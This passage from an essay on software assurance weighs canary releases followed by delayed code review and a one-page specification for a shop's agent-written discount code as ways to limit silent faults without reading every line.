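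A team could also put a moderately risky change through its canary and have someone read the code within a week after release. This would not protect the first users, but it could reduce how long a silent fault lasts, which is the largest factor in the model. It is unsuitable for changes that could do irreversible harm in that week.

Another compromise is to understand what a component is supposed to do and what it is allowed to do, without reading its code. Programmers already treat operating systems and compilers this way. Sebastian Hans (2026), in *Understanding how software works*, objects that those layers have specifications and behave predictably, while generating code from a prompt offers neither.

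His objection is strong against treating the prompt as the program, but weaker against the agent's finished code, which is ordinary software that a team can test, freeze and hold to a specification. The shop could write a one-page specification for its discount code, covering the policy, worked examples, invariants and permission limits.

A wrong price could still get through if it broke no invariant and no example covered it. The specification also needs an owner who understands the business well enough to notice what is missing from it, and who updates it when marketing introduces a new kind of coupon.
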